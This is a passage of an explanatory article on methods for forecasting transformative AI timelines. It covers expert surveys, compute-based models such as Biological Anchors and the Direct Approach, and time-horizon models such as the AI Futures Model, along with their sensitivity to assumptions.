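# Forecasting methods for transformative AI timelines: sensitivity analysis, scenario forecasts and interactive model tools

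## What a timelines forecast claims, and what it means for one to be robust

An AI timelines forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some very consequential level of capability or impact. Such predictions come from surveys of researchers, prediction markets, mathematical models and individual experts, and their central dates range from the next few years to the next century. Most of them can't yet be checked against outcomes, so anyone deciding how far to trust a forecast has to examine how its author arrived at it. Forecasters do this by varying a model's inputs and equations (sensitivity analysis), by describing one future that might follow in detail, with dates (scenario forecasts), and by publishing models whose assumptions readers can change (interactive tools).

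A complete forecast specifies a milestone, a probability distribution over dates, and any conditions on which the probabilities depend. "AGI by 2040" is incomplete because a reader cannot tell what the machine will be able to do, whether 2040 is the forecaster's best guess or outer limit, or whether the forecaster has assumed that investment continues and no war interrupts research.

### The milestone

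Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky. Later authors gave it different measurable definitions, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect, and loosely means AI that does most cognitive work at human level or above.

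The definitions vary widely. Sarma and colleagues list eight in current use, including transformative AI. They define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. A stricter definition requires the system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 using a lenient definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those researchers, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The poll is small, but it shows that for some definitions the forecast date has already passed.

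Two people can also agree on what the machine must do and still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- deployment, when people have built that ability into widely used products and workflows;
- social transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at scale.

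The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before the change raised productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay is a poor guide to how long AI will take. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

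### Dates as distributions

A forecaster who is unsure of the date spreads probability over many years. The median of this distribution is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A tail is the low-probability part of the distribution far from the centre. Timelines distributions usually have a long right tail, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but could take a century or more.

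In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo is forecasting when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to after 2050. Most people who hear "2030" will imagine a year or two either side of it, a much narrower range than his. Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

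Ord suspects that much of the disagreement between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people quoting different parts of similar curves. That probably explains some of it, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data and define AGI the same way still reach very different conclusions.

### How much the target moves the date

The best evidence on how the choice of milestone affects a forecast comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when labour would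 be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

This gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. It is not unique to one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 survey put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may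 also have read "automation" as actual adoption, although the wording told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues also describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, which the question did not. The early ends of the two forecasts are much closer, with a 10% chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations.

Even with the milestone fixed, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, the second within 17. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the published estimate of 2047 weights them equally. To produce it, the team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski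 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 and published them more than 18 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the forecast dates as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received answers from 1,580 people, with a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

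The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. For superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, the conditional median was 2047.

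People quoting this forecast can easily drop the "if it does". An 80% chance of arrival, with half of that by 2050, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' overall probability passes 50% somewhat later, between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because each figure is a median across panellists. The comparison with AI Impacts is also awkward, because high-level machine intelligence covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. It is the harder milestone in those respects, yet the surveyed researchers dated it earlier. The difference must come from something else, such as who answered, the conditions attached, or the wait for a panel to agree.

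Labels do not do much to clarify what a forecast predicts. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forecasts of narrower targets give earlier dates. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations that AI systems will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

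### Where the dates come from

Surveys, the first of four sources, draw on people who know the technology, but that knowledge doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters, as Grace and colleagues concede. Sarma and colleagues mention an old pattern, based on limited data, in which experts predict AGI in about 15 to 25 years no matter when they are asked. The latest survey fits this pattern, with a forecast of about 18 years, but the 2016 survey's forecast was about 45 years.

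Crowd forecasts and prediction markets combine the estimates of many participants, reward accuracy with points or money, and react quickly to news. In early 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was about 2033. However, a platform needs concrete criteria so that its questions can be resolved, and these tend to set a lower bar than the broad idea of AGI, which alone makes the forecast date earlier.

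Quantitative models calculate a date from measured trends, often in effective compute and the time horizon. Effective compute is the number of calculations used to train a system, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If developers use ten times as many calculations and their algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the AI works. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently perhaps faster.

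The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, combines the two. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that, in the original version, the modellers used time horizons to set the effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

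The last source is informed judgement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In most modelling exercises, the modeller also uses judgement at the end to adjust the output for whatever the equations omit. The result is an all-things-considered forecast, which can change even when the model doesn't. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

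### Four ways to be fragile

A forecast is robust if it changes little when reasonable people change its inputs, structure or data. A toy model with invented figures makes the alternatives concrete. Suppose that AI will automate some kind of work once its 50% time horizon reaches 256 hours, a little over six weeks of full-time labour, and that the horizon today is one hour. With a constant doubling time *d*, the wait is

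*wait = d × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)*

The logarithm counts the doublings, here eight. At seven months each, the milestone is 56 months away.

Another reader defines the work as year-long projects of about 2,048 hours each. That adds three doublings and lengthens the wait to 77 months.

**Parameter.** The doubling time might be four months instead of seven. The wait falls to 32 months.

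**Structure.** The doubling time may not be constant. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth), the wait is about 40 months. No choice of *d* in the original formula can represent a shrinking doubling time, so the formula itself has to change.

Errors in the data would change the forecast. If the test tasks were unrepresentative and the true horizon today is half an hour, one more doubling is needed, which lengthens the wait to 63 months. Errors in the older measurements would also distort the estimate of *d*.

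Modellers usually handle uncertainty about parameters with Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller draws a doubling time at random from a stated range, rather than settling on four or seven months, then computes the wait and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the spread of results gives the interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller has expressed as ranges. If the doubling time stays constant within each run, even ten thousand runs don't show what would happen if doublings sped up, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow.

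The width of a distribution thus doesn't determine how robust it is, since one that covers half a century may barely move under any reasonable change, while a narrow one may shift by years. A robust forecast can also be wrong. If a 256-hour horizon turned out to be no help in automating the work, all five answers above would be wrong.

Sensitivity analysis measures how far the forecast date moves when the analyst changes the model or its inputs. It tests parameters most directly, and also tests structure and data when the analyst swaps equations or datasets. To write a scenario, an author has to describe what happens between the trend line and the milestone, which can expose a missing cause or a vague definition that is easy to miss in a formula. A scenario can't measure how much either matters. Interactive tools let readers enter their own values and see whether their disagreement with the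 author changes the date, but only within the structure the author built.

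## Models that start from the computing power required

Compute-based models assume that developers will be able to train transformative AI once they can afford a large enough training run. The modeller estimates how much effective compute would suffice, then projects how much the largest training run will use in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the projection reaches the requirement. Compute is useful for forecasting because researchers can count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic operations), while data and ideas have no standard unit. AI systems have also improved fairly predictably as developers have used more compute.

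### The common recipe

The effective compute available in year *t* is a product:

*E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)*

*S* is spending on the largest training run, in dollars. *H* is the number of FLOP that each dollar buys, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when it equals 1. If *R* is the requirement with base-year algorithms, the milestone arrives in the first year when *E(t)* is at least *R*. With steady growth, the wait in years is

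*wait = log₁₀(R ÷ E₀) ÷ log₁₀(g)*

where *E₀* is today's effective compute and *g* is the factor by which it grows each year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the largest training run costs $100 million and each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that transformative AI requires 10³¹ FLOP, a million times more. If each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 25% more computation and algorithmic efficiency doubles, effective compute grows fivefold a year (2 × 1.25 × 2) and reaches the requirement in 8.6 years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year instead, it takes 6.9 years.

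Raising the requirement a thousandfold, to 10³⁴, adds only 4.3 years to the original answer. Because growth is exponential, errors in the requirement have little effect on these forecasts as long as the growth continues, but it may not. In the example, the training run costs about $38 billion at 10³¹ and about $750 billion at 10³⁴. Modellers therefore cap spending at some share of the economy, and often cap hardware and algorithmic gains too.

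Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, so modellers usually spread probability over a range of values. The chance that it arrives by a given year is then the probability that the requirement is at or below the compute available that year.

### Biological Anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors, is the best-known forecast of this kind. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI if run in many copies. She based her estimate of the computation required on how much had gone into producing the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible.

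Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report sets out several defensible ways to estimate the computing power required. The lifetime anchor counts the calculations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the calculations performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

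The neural network anchors start from a machine that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and ask how much training it would need:

*R = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × data points*

A subjective second is the time the machine takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether an adjustment to the network has helped or hurt. METR's time horizon is a different quantity. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the model and split it into three ranges.

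The genome anchor also assumes that the network computes at the same rate as a brain, but gives it only as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes. The network's training resembles evolution, with feedback arriving over years.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
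| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the anchors are far too low | none given | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra chose the weights and some of the medians by judgement. A direct count for the lifetime anchor gives about 10²⁷. She thought this far too low, because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure would also have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's (DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system) could produce transformative AI. She therefore raised the median tenfold and gave the anchor little weight.

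Her projections of supply begin in 2025, after a rapid expansion she expected. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Until one of these limits is reached, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the milestone by about two and a half years.

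A simple calculation roughly reproduces the median. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon requirement is about 11.5 orders of magnitude higher, a gap that growth of 2.5-fold a year would close in about 29 years, by 2049. The full model, with its limits and range of requirements, gives an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

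### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI published a forecast in 2023 that drops the brain altogether. Its Direct Approach, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, derives the requirement from the way language models improve as they grow. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

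*loss = floor + a ÷ N^0.34 + b ÷ D^0.28*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *a* and *b* are constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the loss approaches a floor, which Epoch takes to be the part of human writing that nobody could predict.

A loss figure doesn't tell anyone what a system can do. Epoch connects the two with an imitation test, in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a human expert or an AI wrote it. The closer the loss is to its floor, the less evidence each token gives the judge. For an ideal judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure,

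*tokens needed ≈ ln 9 ÷ (loss − floor)*

because ln 9, about 2.2, is the amount of evidence that moves even odds to nine to one.

Turning this into a compute requirement takes two more inputs, both from an internal poll of Epoch's staff. The first is how much convincing text would show that the AI can do science. The 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and an average paper has about 5,600. The second is how many times more tokens a human judge needs than an ideal one, with a median of about 53. At the middle values of both inputs, the AI has to fool a person for about 21,000 tokens, or an ideal judge for about 400, so its loss must be within roughly 0.0055 of the floor. With the central values of the scaling law, that requires roughly 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

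Epoch treats such figures as a soft upper bound, since an AI might automate research without learning to imitate researchers word for word. It therefore moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. This adjustment, which rests on a judgement about how loose the bound is, cuts a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP several hundredfold, to about 3 × 10³¹. Epoch also lowers the probability of requirements that developers had already met without producing transformative AI.

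Given projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch offers this as an illustration of what the trends imply, not as its all-things-considered forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* gives a median of 2033 for the same model in May 2024. Epoch revised the inputs several times, which may explain the difference.

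This method avoids comparisons with the brain but still relies on a large assumption, which Convergence Analysis states as "indistinguishability implies competence". A paper can look right but report an experiment that would fail. Epoch could reply that such mistakes also distinguish a machine's text from an expert's, so a good enough judge would eventually notice them. That reply works only if the formula holds about nine orders of magnitude beyond the training runs of 2023, and if the fitted floor represents the real unpredictability of expert writing. The floor could instead be the best that one type of network can do with one type of data.

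### Automating tasks in stages

In both of these models, AI contributes nothing to its own development before the milestone. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy changed this in his Full Takeoff Model (2023), which Epoch programmed and put online with *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He sets the requirement 10,000 times lower for AI that could do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. Between the two levels, the share of tasks that AI could automate rises with effective compute. A task counts as one AI could automate if organisations would find it profitable to hand over to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year, even if they haven't done so.

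The model also calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, where Cotra had assumed a steady rate. With Davidson's settings, every doubling of research inputs produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency:

*efficiency gain = (growth in research inputs)^1.25*

If research inputs grow 2.4-fold, algorithmic efficiency triples. AI that automates research tasks adds to these inputs, so algorithms improve faster, effective compute rises, and AI can automate more tasks. Davidson estimated that research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of the cognitive work in AI research, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this feedback cut the time AI took to go from automating 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. Investment also rises as AI becomes more profitable, which shortens this time further.

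With Davidson's chosen settings, the model predicts full automation around 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on these forecasts, gives the model's median as 2043. Both dates are about a decade earlier than Cotra's.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) extends the feedback to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute automates tasks, which raises economic output, and some of that output goes back into AI. The model has a module for each of these steps.

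The automation module separates the compute used to train an AI from the compute used to run it. Each task has a level of training at which an AI can do it with the least running compute. An AI with somewhat less training needs more running compute, and below a certain level of training it can't do the task at all. Running compute divided by the amount each task needs gives the number of "digital workers", measured as the number of human workers needed to do the same work.

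In GATE, huge numbers of digital workers may raise output only modestly because the model treats tasks as complements. Plentiful accounting, for example, doesn't make up for a shortage of builders. Suppose the economy has two equal groups of tasks and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can stand in for another, is 0.5. AI automates one group and multiplies the labour available for it by 100. The combined labour input only doubles if workers can't change jobs, but roughly quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. Epoch includes both extremes. The default is that workers move freely, which Epoch describes as relatively aggressive.

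GATE calculates how much the economy invests by solving for the choices of an imaginary planner who wants to maximise the present value of consumption. The planner has perfect foresight by default, but an optional setting makes investors unsure how much compute automation will take, which probably slows investment. GATE leaves out limits on training data, productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, and new kinds of work that might appear as old ones disappear. According to the AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters.

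Some of Epoch's later work suggests that the feedback could be weaker than the number of digital researchers implies. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on doing research in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has taken over the research.

### What newer data does to the dates

The original dates from Biological Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model are outdated because effective compute has grown much faster than either modeller assumed. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year and the assumed growth at 3.6-fold. The 3.6 figure is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, probably because Cotra expected a surge before 2025. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices. Their main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year.

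Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains chiefly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot do so for a system nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been well below the rate of progress that followed. Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate to the choice of task, since later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

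Repeating the rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor with growth of 10.7-fold a year, and the same estimate of what the brain does, gives 2031 instead of 2049. The new date assumes that growth continues at that pace for the whole period, although spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely.

John Crox re-ran the Full Takeoff Model in 2025 and obtained a date of about 2030. The result reflects both newer growth figures and a lower computing requirement, although Astral Codex Ten credits the growth figures. The growth figures alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This implied that full automation was much closer than Davidson had thought, so he cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. His figure of 2030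 is an average that allows for more conservative and more aggressive assumptions.

Better data therefore accounts for only part of the shift. Crox admitted that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence, and considered values from 1% to 10%. The AI Futures Project also reports that the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s after updating. Sarma and colleagues say that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, and want independent researchers to test these models much more rigorously. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same basic method and several draw on Epoch's data.

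### The step from compute to capability

Every model in this family assumes that a given amount of compute will produce a given ability. Measurements can correct the growth rates, but they can't confirm that assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought this made Cotra's whole method unsound. He saw no reason to trust the anchors, and he expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. To illustrate his point, Astral Codex Ten notes that people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and that a multiplier on existing resources would describe this change badly.

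The modellers reply that they are estimating a soft upper bound. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and if someone finds a cleverer one, AI will arrive sooner. This answers only half of the objection, because if today's methods would fail at any scale, the estimated requirement isn't an upper bound. Cotra partly allows for this by giving a 10% probability to all the anchors being far too low, but nothing in the model determines whether 10% is enough.

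Astral Codex Ten defends the anchors on different grounds, arguing that the extreme ones roughly cancel out and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. So the date doesn't depend much on how Cotra weighted the evolution and lifetime anchors, but it still depends on the assumption that a machine with a brain's computing power and enough training will have something like a brain's abilities.

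Since 2020, AI has kept improving fairly smoothly with effective compute, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, which supports Cotra on one part of the dispute. On timing, the evidence better supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that her dates were too late. Neither result tests the estimated requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, because nobody can compare it with the true figure until a transformative system exists.

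Epoch acknowledges in *GATE* that very little empirical evidence exists for the parameters that translate compute into automated tasks. The AI Futures Project based the requirement in the original version of its model on time horizons, which it considered better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

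## Models that extrapolate capability trends and automate AI research

Some forecasters estimate how far AI has to go by extrapolating from what it can already do, rather than from how much computing a brain does. Like Davidson's model, theirs also calculate how much AI will speed up its own development.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest model of this kind multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings between the present time horizon and the required one, as in the earlier toy example.

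Suppose AI has a time horizon of 12 hours, the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours (about a working year), and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching the milestone then takes 7.38 doublings, or 29.5 months.

METR can measure the present horizon and the doubling time, with some error, but nobody can measure the required horizon because no AI has reached the milestone yet. The forecaster has to guess which horizon on a set of test tasks will correspond to the ability to do a whole job. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether a one-month horizon (at 80% success) would be enough to automate coding at an AI company or whether it would take a 100-year horizon. Those values differ by a factor of 1,200, which is about 10 doublings, or 41 months at the pace assumed above.

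The right value may be infinite. One natural reading of a 12-hour horizon is that an employer should use the AI for shorter tasks and a person for longer ones. On that reading, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. This is one reason some forecasters prefer superexponential growth.

The calculation also models progress as a function of time alone. But AI companies make progress by adding chips and researchers, and growth in both could slow as companies reach limits on investment, energy or chip production. Progress could also accelerate if AI speeds up the research.

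### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025, which tries to account for both effects. It makes the time horizon depend on effective compute instead of calendar time.

Suppose effective compute in the example above grows eightfold a year, which is three doublings. The horizon also doubles three times a year, so each doubling of the horizon takes one doubling of effective compute, and the milestone requires about 167 times today's effective compute. If growth stays at eightfold a year, the wait is still 29.5 months. If it slows to fourfold, the wait rises to 44 months, and if automated research raises it to sixteenfold, the wait falls to 22 months. The actual model also lets successive doublings of the horizon become easier or harder.

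The main inputs are projections of the leading AI company's computing supply and human workforce. The model then repeats the same cycle of calculations:

1. It adds the work of AI coding agents to that of human programmers to get the total amount of coding labour.
2. It combines coding labour with the compute available for experiments. Neither can fully replace the other, so extra programmers achieve little if they have no chips on which to test their code.
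3. It adjusts for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.
4. The resulting research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, but each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
5. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, which determines how well AI can code and how good its research taste is in the next cycle.

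The forecast has three stages, all with the same equations. The first ends with the Automated Coder, defined here as an AI that could replace all the human programmers at today's leading company, using 5% of the company's compute, and keep the project moving at least as fast as those programmers would without AI. To find how much effective compute this requires, the modeller extends the trend in time horizons to a horizon that seems sufficient and reads off the effective compute at that point. After this milestone, the time horizon no longer affects the results.

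The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the research taste of the company's best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. The length of this stage depends partly on how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives and how quickly it improves. The modellers estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. Automated coding also speeds up this stage, but by less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments.

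In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The endpoint is artificial superintelligence, which in this model means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The modellers translate research ability into general ability only very roughly.

The speed of the third stage depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Better research taste makes experiments more productive, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. At the modellers' median settings, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains from taste. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings would take 26 years if the first took one year. But the doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations.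 In 17%, each takes no more than about 70% as long as the one before, so ten would take at most a little over three years if the first took one. A growing supply of compute shortens these times. The simulated third stages range from a few months to much longer periods in which progress stalls until more chips arrive.

In August 2026 the modellers added the time needed to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Earlier versions were detailed but left out this step, even though it seems obvious in a real company.

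### Why the modellers adjust the output

Data support only some of the parameter values, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They also know of several causes that the equations omit. Each modeller therefore chooses his own settings and then adjusts the resulting distribution.

Eli Lifland, one of the four, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, moving the median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. This is weak support for such adjustments, since neither date had arrived. His other reason was that the model implicitly assumes improvements in training data keep pace with improvements in algorithms, while he suspects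 that data will sometimes hold AI back.

These adjustments affected the tail more, moving Lifland's 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, so most of the extra probability he gave to very late dates came from judgement about the model rather than the simulations.

He adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction, raising the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. The model covers the automation of software research but not of chip design, chip production or the wider economy, all of which could increase the supply of compute.

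Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution at both ends. His intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he worried about relying so heavily on time horizons and felt he should err on the side of caution. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, also decided that his results were too confident. He cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

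In its August update, the AI Futures Project clarified that these probabilities now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of the forecasters had allowed for governments slowing AI down, while others had not. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but expects regulation or a deliberate pause would therefore forecast later dates than the published ones.

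### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. He found the model hard to understand and thought its results depended far too much on how time horizons grow. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

One equation describes how fast software improves:

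*S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)*

The other gives the share of AI research that AI can automate:

*f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *S* is algorithmic efficiency, and *S′* is the rate at which it rises.
- *L* is human labour and *C* is compute, both projected separately and fed into the model.
- *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do.
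- *α* and *ζ* set how much research output rises with labour and with compute.
- *β* sets how quickly further software improvements become harder.
- *E* is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks.
- *v* is the automation velocity, which sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation.
- *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

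The term *L ÷ (1 − f)* represents the feedback from automation. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI has automated half of them, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, it gets a hundred times as much. But labour has sharply diminishing returns in this model. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, *α* is about 0.21, so a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 2.6 times. Compute has a much larger exponent, so a tenfold increase raises output almost fivefold.

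Software also gets harder to improve. At the middle value of *β*, 0.65, research output has to grow about 4.5-fold for each tenfold gain in efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative:

- The time horizon does not grow superexponentially. Algorithmic efficiency improves fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and the equations determine its growth after that.
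- AI never automates all of AI research, although it gets closer and closer. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI eventually automates all coding.
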